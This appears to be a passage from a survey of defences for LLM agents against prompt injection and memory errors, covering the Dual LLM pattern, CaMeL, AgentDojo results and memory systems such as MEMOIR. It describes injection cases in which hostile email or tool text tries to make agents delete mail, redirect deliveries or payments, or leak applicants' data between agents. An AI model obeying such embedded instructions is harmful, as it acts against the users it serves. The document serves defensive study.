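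Most of the errors described so far involved no attacker, but many spread the way an attack does, with one model acting on text that gave no sign of being wrong. The defences in this section limit the actions that a reading model's output can trigger, so they also limit the harm from some accidental errors.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. The quarantined model has no tools and reads anything an outsider could have written. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores their results in named variables and gives the privileged model only the names.

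Willison shows how this works when a user asks for a summary of her latest email.

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email and names the result `VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `VAR1`. The controller puts the text of the email into the quarantined model's prompt.
4. The quarantined model writes the summary. The controller stores it as `VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
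5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `VAR2` to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete all her mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. It might copy the instruction into the summary, but the privileged model never reads the summary.

Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. A contradiction judge that answers "duplicate", "merge", "contradict" or "novel" would qualify. A compaction summary wouldn't, because the acting model has to read it to continue its work. The pattern therefore suits judges much better than it suits the summarisers that caused most of the problems in long tasks.

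Willison described his own Dual LLM proposal as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, so it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in hostile text. The summary shown to the user could also contain a persuasive lie.

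### What CaMeL adds

The quarantined model also supplies values that the privileged model uses without seeing them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

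*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) points out this flaw and presents CaMeL, a system built to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) both explain how it works.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. The program determines which tools can run, in what order and under what conditions, before any model has read the outside text.
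2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an outside text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies a typed field for the answer. A typed field accepts only values of a certain form, such as an email address or a date.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels, so an address extracted from an email remains marked as coming from that email.
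5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a short function that looks at the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The system can also ask the user to approve a doubtful call.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, has a compact rule for inheriting labels. It ranks the origins of a value from most to least trusted: text in the program itself, the user, outside tools, and the quarantined model. If the program computes $v$ from the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

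$$\text{origin}(v) = \max\big(\text{origin}(x_1), \dots, \text{origin}(x_n)\big)$$

where a higher rank means less trust. One untrusted ingredient is enough to make the result untrusted.

### Sending a lamp to an address in an email

Suppose a user wants to send a lamp to her sister, who has just moved within Boston. She asks the agent to order it and to take the address from her sister's latest email, which mentions that she has left 4 Elm Street and now lives at 12 Oak Street. The privileged model hasn't seen the email. It writes a program like this one, which follows the form of Willison's example:

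```
email = get_latest_email(sender="sister")
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the sender's current postal address in [email]",
    output_schema=PostalAddress
)
place_order(item="lamp", deliver_to=address)
```

The interpreter fetches the email, which the policy always permits. The quarantined model reads it and fills in the street, city and postcode that `PostalAddress` requires. The interpreter labels the result as coming from an email. Suppose the policy for `place_order` accepts any address in the user's address book and asks her to approve any other. The Oak Street address isn't in her address book, so the program shows it to her and waits for approval, like the permission gate that could have protected Yue's inbox. She approves it, and the shop sends the lamp there.

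The table shows what happens if something goes wrong along the way.

| Problem | What the program does | Where the lamp goes |
|---|---|---|
| The email contains an instruction to buy gift cards as well | Nothing, because the plan has no such step | Oak Street |
| The email contains an instruction to use a stranger's address | Asks the user, because the address is new | Nowhere, unless she approves |
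| The quarantined model returns a sentence and no address | Rejects the answer, because it doesn't fit the typed field | Nowhere, until it gets a valid answer |
| The quarantined model returns 21 Oak Street | Asks the user, because the address is new | 21 Oak Street, unless she notices |
| The quarantined model returns 4 Elm Street | Places the order, because the address is in her address book | Elm Street |

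In the last row, every part of CaMeL works as designed, but the lamp still goes to the wrong home. The quarantined model has no tools, its answer is a well-formed address, and the policy allows that address because the user trusts it. A stricter policy based only on the label would require her to confirm Elm Street too, but she might easily approve an address she has used for years.

### Checking that the address is right

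A source label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The program therefore needs a separate check for correctness, and some obvious checks are too weak. Checking that the returned address appears word for word in the email would reject 21 Oak Street but accept Elm Street, because the email mentions both homes. Checking a postal database would only confirm that both addresses exist.

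A second source would help, as the directory of clearances did for access requests, if it doesn't share the reader's error. Here it could be the sister, or the user, who knows about the move. How the program asks the user to confirm the address also matters. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tracing an answer back to the text behind it could help people check a quarantined model's output. If the confirmation showed "4 Elm Street" beside the sentence about leaving Elm Street, the user would have a good chance of spotting the mistake.

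CaMeL's designers suggest using a smaller model for the quarantined role, since extracting a value is easier than writing a program. A smaller model would be cheaper and could run on the user's own computer, which would keep her email from the company that hosts the privileged model. The plan would be just as safe, because the quarantined model can't call tools whatever its size. But a smaller model may return the wrong address more often, and CaMeL can't detect that error.

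### Limiting what a reader can return

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They don't expect general-purpose agents built on current language models to meet this standard, so they describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs. One is the Dual LLM pattern. In another, which they illustrate with CaMeL, the model writes a program before anything reads the untrusted text.

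A simpler pattern makes the agent commit to a fixed list of tool calls. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to her boss, a hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can change the message's content. Committing to a list of tools isn't always enough, because an agent allowed only to find and move files could still put confidential ones on a public drive.

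Another pattern, map-reduce, gives each document to a separate model with no tools and restricts the form of its answer. The program then combines the answers. A hostile document can corrupt only the answer about itself. The table shows which attacks remain possible in some of the cases from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including one where a quarantined model may write free-form text.

| Task | What the reader may return | What hostile text can still do |
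|---|---|---|
| Find this month's invoices | Yes or no for each file | Get its own file counted as an invoice |
| Rank job applicants | Scores or set fields for each résumé | Improve that applicant's rank |
| Pass a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis system | A structured form with no free text | Misstate the symptoms |
| Draft a reply to an email | Free text that the planner never reads | Change the reply or hide private data in it |

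The narrower the output, the less an attacker can do with it, but even a yes or no can be false. A form that leaves no room for an injected instruction can still contain a misstated symptom, which could matter a great deal to the patient.

Restricting the output also makes the agent less useful. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider letting the planner see third-party software only as a formal description of its functions, with method names of at most 30 characters. This leaves little room for an attack, but the planner loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally use.

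### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. The benchmark hides an attacker's instructions in tool outputs, then records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with its own measurements of the same model.

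| GPT-4o with | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| A model that filters tool results | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |

These are 2025 results for a model from 2024. CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when there was no attack. Under attack it completed slightly more, because the injected instructions often distracted the undefended agent. The comparison is rough, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published ones instead. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a commentary from a security company, gives a completion rate of 67% without naming the model.

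In the last row of the table, a second language model that simply removes suspicious instructions from tool results also stopped every attack, and the agent completed more tasks than with CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the attacks in such benchmarks are too weak, and they propose stronger ones. A score of zero on AgentDojo therefore doesn't show whether a defence rules out a whole class of attacks by design or is a filter that happens to catch these ones. Willison argues that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, since attackers will look for the remaining 1%. On this view, CaMeL is preferable because of its design, and the benchmark result adds little support.

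Later tests have mostly confirmed CaMeL's security, though some found a larger drop in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but when not under attack it completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL through their own adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

The policy checks' contribution to CaMeL's security is less clear. All 105 attacks in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) failed against CaMeL even without policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that some injections in the banking tasks succeeded with the checks off, but none did with them on. Turning the checks on also halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. The checks should matter most in banking, because an attacker can redirect a payment by changing the account number, without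 adding a step to the plan.

### Why tasks fail, and what they cost

Some of the failures occur because CaMeL's privileged model plans without seeing the data. It has to write the code for reading a tool's result in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result and then decide how to read it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of each tool's output format before CaMeL performed reasonably.

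Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, where one agent assigns professional tasks to four specialised ones. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. An LLM judge, given the expected actions and outputs for comparison, decided whether each task had succeeded. The researchers ran CaMeL without policies, so a deployed system with strict policies might lose more.

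*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that better planning can't help if the necessary steps appear only in the untrusted text. Suppose the lamp arrives broken and the user asks the agent to follow the return instructions in the shop's email. The privileged model can't plan steps it isn't allowed to read, and letting the email supply them would remove the protection.

The policies can also block legitimate work. FIDES, a related system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), has a policy that allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. When *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's rules to AgentDojo, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks. It completed 62.5% under a policy that tracked the source of each piece of data in more detail, and 83.7% with only a filter on which tools it could use.

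One cause is that nobody can tell which parts of the input a language model used. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a system has to assume that the output depends on all of them. If a model summarises nine emails from colleagues and one from a stranger, the whole summary carries the stranger's label, even if the stranger's email contributed nothing to it.

CaMeL also uses more computation, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues put at 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than simple filters, partly because a program takes longer to write than a single tool call. Based on GPT-4's speed, Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails one after another could add more than ten seconds. Newer models may be faster, but CaMeL would still need the extra calls.

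### Policies that people have to write

Someone has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. *SPA* (2026) notes that such a system's guarantees depend on those policies being correct and complete. If the developer writes a rule for `place_order` but forgets the tool that changes the address of an existing order, an injected address could get through that tool. Willison, who welcomed CaMeL, was uneasy about leaving such rules to users.

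CaMeL also checks a call only when the program reaches it. If the program charges the user's card in one call and sets the delivery address in the next, a policy that rejects the address comes too late to stop the payment. CaMeLoT instead checks the whole program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a map of possible execution paths, and a verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule, such as "never place an order before the user has confirmed the address". If the tool finds one, CaMeLoT describes it to the privileged model, which can add the missing confirmation and try again. This avoids wasted work, but the map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs. Rules that depend on an actual value, such as whether an address is in the address book, can still be checked only while the program runs.

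### Where the labels get lost

The labels protect a value only as far as the interpreter tracks it, and Garby and colleagues describe a gap in CaMeL's tracking. If a program changes a variable because of a secret, such as a bank balance, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. But if the program skips the change because of the secret, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the balance. A policy could then allow the program to send that value to an outsider. The privileged model would be unlikely to write such code, since it never reads the attacker's text, but CaMeL's guarantee is still weaker than it appears. Garby and colleagues offer an alternative whose tracking they have proved correct with a proof-checking program.

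Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked the first to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applications. It got the applications from the second agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary into a request to the third agent. The third agent treated this request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the summary. The summary still contained an instruction that had been hidden in the applications, and the third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

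This was rare in the larger test, a version of AgentDojo with several agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. All the remaining successes came from untrusted text that one agent had passed to another as an instruction. The fix splits each request into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of variables that it doesn't. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the variables keep their labels when they reach the next agent. With this change, no attack succeeded, but task success on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

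A memory store can create the same problem between sessions. If the agent saves the sister's address as a plain sentence and a later session loads it into the privileged model's instructions, the model would read text from an email as if the user had written it. To prevent this, the store has to keep the label with the fact, and the program has to restore both when it retrieves them. Mem0 and LangMem did not do this with the remark about Alice's promotion, since their entries no longer showed who had made it.

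## Two memory designs in which the model labels and code decides

In the Dual LLM pattern, a controller can safely act on a quarantined model's answer if the answer must be one of a few fixed words. Two memory systems treat stored facts similarly. In *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a program merges or retires records based on a judge's one-word verdicts, but archives the originals. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026), a model describes each memory, and fixed code decides how the acting model may use that memory.

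### Merging, retiring and digesting

MEMOIR stores new material without calling a model. After every eight queries, a background process looks for records to tidy up.

A merge replaces several overlapping records with one shorter record. The program proposes groups of records that have similar embeddings or have helped answer the same questions. A large Llama model, prompted to keep both sides of any conflict, writes the merged record. A smaller Llama model then judges the merged record three times, using a different prompt to check whether every fact survives, to go through the facts as a checklist, and to search for a lost detail. Each time it should answer LOSSLESS or LOSSY.

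If $C$ is the group of original records and $z$ is the merged one, the program makes the replacement only if

$$c(C,z) \ge 0.6, \qquad \kappa(C,z) \ge 0.45, \qquad |z| \le 0.9\sum_{m \in C}|m|$$

Here $c$ is the share of LOSSLESS votes, and $\kappa$ is the share of the originals' words, excluding common ones such as "the", that remain in the merged record. The last condition requires the new record to be at least 10% shorter than the originals combined. One merged record of greetings and small talk received two LOSSLESS votes out of three but kept only 27.9% of those words, so the program rejected it. The program tests the wording separately because a faithful paraphrase can still be hard to find by word search.

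Retiring a record means marking it inactive because a newer one has replaced it. The program considers a pair of records only if their similarity is at least 0.85 and a simple word-based detector finds a sign of conflict. It puts the pair in date order and gives the judge three prompts, one of which tells it to argue for keeping the old record. The judge answers each prompt with SUPERSEDES or INDEPENDENT, and the program retires the older record if at least two answers are SUPERSEDES. The program stores the verdicts, both dates and a link between the records, so a developer can reverse the change.

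The date order prevents the judge from retiring the February record about Austin in favour of the January record about Boston. But the program might never show the judge this pair, because neither "I live in Boston" nor "I moved to Austin" contains a negation, and contradicting pairs in the MemStrata test fell below the similarity threshold on average. Similarity scores vary between embedding models, but such a strict filter probably causes many false keeps.

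A digest adds new records and removes nothing. A model writes short factual sentences, which may combine information from several records, and two further prompts check that the sources support them. The program keeps the digest only if both checks pass. In one case, a digest turned a stray mention of a painting into a separate factual claim. One check accepted it, but the check for fabrications rejected it, so the program discarded the digest.

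### An unreadable verdict counts as a no

A judge may return a long explanation, or the call may fail. MEMOIR's program reads the first word of the first non-blank line and counts the answer as a yes only if that word is the expected approving one. It counts everything else as a no, including errors, unrecognised answers and "not lossless".

An ordinary merge can still go ahead with one unreadable answer, because its threshold of 0.6 requires only two votes out of three. A digest, or a merge involving a record that has proved especially useful, needs a unanimous vote, so a single failure stops it. The first-word rule would also wrongly count "Lossless, except for the date" as approval.

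In a small test on two conversations, four merges passed with the threshold at 0.4 or 0.6, and none passed at 0.8 or 1.0. With only three votes, these four thresholds amount to two rules, since 0.4 and 0.6 both require a majority and 0.8 and 1.0 both require a unanimous vote. Each of the four merges must therefore have had two votes in favour and a third that was either against or unreadable.

### What MEMOIR preserved

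Anand and colleagues tested the merges on ten long conversations from LoCoMo. A model from a different family, Mistral-7B, checked each operation for lost information. They also took 1,120 questions that the memory could answer before the merges and counted how many it could no longer answer afterwards.

| Method | Change in active store | Operations that lost information | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
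| Merging with the three conditions | −1.42% | 0 of 100 | 3 |
| Merging without them | −1.55% | 18 of 100 | 24 |
| Merging and deleting without them | −7.15% | 385 of 615 | 65 |

The conditions prevented most of the damage, but they also left merging with little benefit. The active store shrank by 1.42%, and the system saves no storage overall because the program archives the originals.

Zero losses in 100 merges is compatible with a true loss rate of up to $1 - 0.05^{1/100}$, or about 2.95%, if the merges are independent and Mistral is always right. Mistral can detect losses, since it found 18 among the unchecked merges, but it may miss some of the same details that the Llama judge misses.

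Other parts of the design mattered less. Requiring a unanimous vote for especially useful records made no measurable difference. Giving a merged record the highest usefulness score among its originals raised the share of needed evidence in the top five search results by 0.20 percentage points.

The evidence on retiring records is preliminary. The program retired 24 records and the audit found no mistakes, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 11.73%. Retirement prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated records. With GPT-4o-mini, MEMOIR's cautious design answered 41.2% of LoCoMo questions correctly, compared with 57.0% for Mem0's graph variant.

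### Labels from a model, permissions from code

MEMOIR controls what happens to a record in the store, while Liu and Ding's design controls how the acting model may use it. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user has owned bitcoin since 2013. If she asks how to buy some, the assistant can skip the basics. If she asks what to invest in, the memory is not evidence that bitcoin would be a good choice. The memory is irrelevant if she wants help with a résumé.

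Their main design handles each request in six steps.

1. The program retrieves the memories that best match the request.
2. A model reads the request, the recent conversation and all of these memories together. It works out whether the answer concerns the user, someone else or the world, and what kind of task it is.
3. The model splits each memory into separate claims. "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" contains a preference and a factual claim.
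4. It labels each claim with attributes, including its kind, its subject, how certain it is and whether it is current.
5. Fixed code maps these attributes to one of five permitted uses, such as applying a constraint or mentioning the user's opinion, or to denial.
6. The program gives the acting model the permitted claims, grouped by use, and leaves out the denied ones.

Code always chooses the permission from the model's labels, so a developer can read the rules, test them on every combination of labels, and change them without retraining anything.

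In a simpler version, the model labels whole memories and the code handles uncertain ones according to their kind. If it is unclear whether a constraint or preference still applies, the code keeps it as supporting context, but it leaves out uncertain beliefs and factual claims. This is more careful than leaving out everything uncertain, because dropping an instruction such as "don't delete anything until I confirm" could do more harm than keeping it too long.

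### The cost in useful memories

Liu and Ding tested both versions on four tasks with 300 questions each. The table shows the percentage of failures, as judged by a language model. The relevance filter is their reconstruction of an existing method that admits memories based on their relevance to the request.

| Failure | All memories | Relevance filter | Labels on whole memories | Labels on separate claims |
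|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference distorts a factual answer | 45.2 | 45.5 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| The model applies a preference where it doesn't belong | 33.3 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 25.3 |
| The model trusts a memory over the evidence supplied | 91.7 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| The model ignores a preference it should use | 14.7 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 20.0 |

The labels reduced harmful uses of memory but also blocked helpful ones. With separate claims, the model ignored a useful preference in about 16 more of the 300 cases, and accuracy on that task fell from 66.3% to 60.3%. Before the test, Liu and Ding had required an overall improvement of at least 10 points, with no task losing more than 3 points of accuracy. The design missed both targets, with an improvement of 8.8 points and a loss of 6.0.

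Part of the gain came from using fewer memories. When every method admitted the same number, preferences distorted 23.3% of factual answers with memories chosen by label, 31.7% with memories chosen at random and 44.3% with the most relevant memories. Relevance probably did worst because a misleading preference is usually about the same topic as the question. The model answered 75.3% of the factual questions correctly with no memories and 75.9% with labels, so on this task the labels removed the harm that memory caused, but memory brought no benefit.

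### Ordering the lamp

The following example system combines MEMOIR's reversible records with Liu and Ding's separation of labels from rules, though neither paper describes this exact system. The system compares each new address with the stored one and has three rules for using addresses.

| What the labels show | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| The user's current home, as she stated it | Answer questions and fill in a draft order |
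| A former home | Answer questions about the past |
| An uncertain home, or two current ones | Ask the user which is right |

The ordering tool has its own rule, like a CaMeL policy. Regardless of how the memory is labelled, the tool ships nothing until the user has confirmed the address for this order.

On 1 February, the user writes that she has moved to Austin. The judge correctly labels this as replacing the Boston address, and the program marks Boston as a former home and links it to the new record. When she orders the lamp in March, the code permits only Austin in the draft. The tool shows her the Austin address with her February message, she takes a few seconds to confirm it, and the lamp goes to Austin.

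Suppose that, just before ordering, she says "I'm in Boston this week", and the judge wrongly decides that she has moved back. The program retires Austin and labels Boston as her current home. The code then applies its rules correctly to the wrong labels, and the acting model drafts an order to Boston.

The tool shows her the Boston address, the remark it came from and the Austin address it replaced. She notices the words "this week" and chooses Austin. The program reactivates the Austin record and relabels the remark as a visit. She fixes this false drop with one correction, but if she had approved the order without reading it, the lamp would have gone to Boston.

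A false keep is easier to handle. If the judge's answers to the February message are unreadable, Boston and Austin both remain current, and the code prompts her to choose between them.

| Error | Cost when ordering the lamp | Cost when asking about the weather at home |
|---|---|---|
| None | A quick confirmation | None |
| False keep | A choice between two addresses | A choice between two cities |
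| False drop | A correction, or a misdirected lamp if she misses the error | The forecast for the wrong city |

As a hypothetical example, if a wrong address reached the draft in 5% of orders and the user missed 10% of those errors, 0.5% of lamps would go to the wrong city. She may miss the error more often when the address is a former home, because it looks familiar.

### When the labels or rules are wrong

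The wrong labels in the lamp example are realistic. Liu and Ding also tested 180 pairs of requests where a small change in the situation determines whether a memory is appropriate. Of the claims that the model should have marked for restriction, it labelled 56% as ordinary context, and the code denied only 8%. The acting model handled both requests correctly in 35.6% of pairs, compared with 31.1% when it saw every memory, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the reference labels may be debatable, but good rules can't make up for labels this unreliable.

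A correct label may not help either if the acting model still sees a misleading memory. Vinayaka found that models follow wrong labels, and Liu and Ding found that they can disregard warnings. In one test, the program attached notes to the memories and told the model to acknowledge the memories without adopting them. The model still brought memories into unrelated topics in 42.5% of cases. When the program removed low-scoring memories and kept the same notes on the rest, the rate fell to 25.0%.

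Removing a memory from the acting model's context therefore works better than labelling it, but a mistaken removal is then harder for that model to detect. In the lamp example, the ordering tool handles this by showing the retired address to the user but not to the acting model.

The rules can also be wrong. A rule that allows only one current home would be wrong for a user who spends summers in Boston and winters in Austin. A rule that bars every memory from an untrusted source would also block harmless uses. According to *SAFE-Mem*, withholding whole records can reduce authorised use by up to 40 percentage points, so it bases permission on both a claim's source and its intended use. An agent might then be allowed to use an outsider's message to answer a question, but not to authorise a payment.

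### Stale facts that a refusal leaves behind

When MEMOIR rejects an unclear verdict, the outdated record stays active and can still mislead the agent. *STALE* includes a case where a user had moved from Seattle to Austin but asked for resources in Seattle. The memory system ranked the old Seattle record first and the best Austin record tenth. An agent that read only the top five would have seen no evidence of the move.

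Blocking an action has the same weakness. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a coding agent's memory wrongly records that a branch of a project is unprotected, so the agent tries to overwrite it. A permission check can stop the command, but it doesn't change the record, so the agent may try again in the next task.

StateWise looks for the record that led the agent to propose an action by changing or removing one record at a time and having the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the program checks that record. It looks up facts about the computer directly and asks the developer only about the developer's intentions. It then saves the correction, keeps the original record, and has the agent plan again.

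On 150 coding cases, the agent acted correctly 93.3% of the time with StateWise and 38.7% without it when its records were corrupted. It took no unsafe actions with StateWise. Peng and colleagues built these cases themselves, and coding suits the method because a program can look up many of the facts. Other facts, such as where the user lives, may not be recorded anywhere on her computer.

Thorough checking also takes time. When a stored fact changes, StateGraph, a system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), traces which other facts depend on it and sends a plan back for revision if the plan relies on an outdated fact. It took 92 seconds per case, compared with 45 seconds for ordinary retrieval.

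### Learning what to admit

A developer can also learn the rules from examples instead of writing them by hand. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, score each candidate memory before storing it:

$$S(m) = w_1U + w_2C + w_3N + w_4R + w_5T$$

A language model estimates only how useful the memory will be ($U$). Ordinary code calculates how closely the memory matches the wording of the conversation ($C$), how much it differs from stored memories ($N$), how recent it is ($R$), and how long that type of information usually stays relevant ($T$). The system learns the weights and the admission threshold from labelled conversations.

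On 225 test candidates, the system admitted 97.2% of the useful memories, but only 41.7% of the memories it admitted were useful. The best competing system admitted every useful memory, but only 37.1% of the memories it admitted were useful. Raising the first system's threshold from 0.55 to 0.65 or more made it miss over 40% of the useful memories. The type of information mattered most. F1 fell from 0.583 to 0.476 without this factor, which makes a simple distinction between lasting preferences and passing moods.

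These figures measure whether a memory is worth keeping, but a useful memory can still be false. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) instead defines admission precision as the share of stored facts that are correct according to their source. An outdated address would still count as correct, because "I live in Boston" matches the January conversation. When two memories conflict, Zhang and colleagues replace the old one with a merged version if the new one scores higher. They don't describe archiving the original, so a bad merge could be permanent.

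A system can also learn from what happens after the agent uses a memory. In *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a router compares the result with the memory, $u_{\text{mem}}$, to the result without it, $u_0$:

$$d = u_{\text{mem}} - u_0$$

A negative $d$ means the memory did harm. By default, the router uses the latest result for the same fact to decide whether to show that fact again. If recent results show that pooling feedback across all facts works better, it does that instead. Pooling helps when several facts become outdated together, as when someone moves and her address, commute and gym all change. The router beat both fixed approaches in all 30 test settings.

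But the feedback arrives only after the agent has acted, so the router might learn that the Boston address is outdated only after a lamp has been sent there. One version also chooses at random in a small share of cases so that it can keep learning, which is reasonable for restaurant suggestions but not for deliveries. For deliveries, a learned filter could choose which addresses to suggest, and a fixed rule could still require confirmation.

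### When to ask the user

Requiring confirmation for every order would be tiresome, and Peng and colleagues cite research showing that repeated confirmations encourage routine approval.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that whether an agent should confirm a memory before using it depends on the action as well as the memory. An agent might send routine papers to a two-month-old address without asking, but should confirm the same address before sending something valuable.

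For a check that always gives the right answer, their model leads to a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the address is wrong, $h$ the harm from using a wrong address, $a$ the cost of not placing the order, and $c$ the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

$$c + pa < \min(ph,\; a)$$

The left side is the cost of asking, plus the cost of cancelling the order multiplied by the probability $p$ that the address is wrong. The right side is the smaller of the expected harm of going ahead and the cost of cancelling without asking. Suppose $p$ is 5%, asking costs 1 and cancelling costs 10, so the left side is 1.5. If a misdirected letter costs 5, the expected harm of sending it is 0.25, so the agent should go ahead. If a misdirected lamp costs 100, the expected harm is 5, so the agent should ask.

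If the check is unreliable, there can be a level of harm above which the agent should refuse without asking, because even approval wouldn't make the action safe enough. A user who approves everything is an unreliable check, and too many routine questions can encourage that habit, making the important questions less useful.

Wang and colleagues tested this approach on simulated tasks. Choosing checks according to the action lowered the average cost of checking by 33.9% compared with a fixed policy that had the same information. It also allowed 44.2% of the proposed actions, compared with 38.8% under the fixed policy, and neither policy approved a harmful one. Running every available check cost more and had a harmful approval rate of 23.7%, so more checking isn't always safer. The test measured the cost of simulated checks and didn't include people who grow tired of answering.

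Another way to spare the user is to have a model confirm instead. *PerMIT* (2026), a memory system that hides untrusted records from the acting model until a check approves them, lets the user, a model or both do the checking. Using a model avoids user fatigue, but a model that reads the same mistaken record as the judge may approve the same wrong address. In the lamp example, the user is the better check because she knows her own address.
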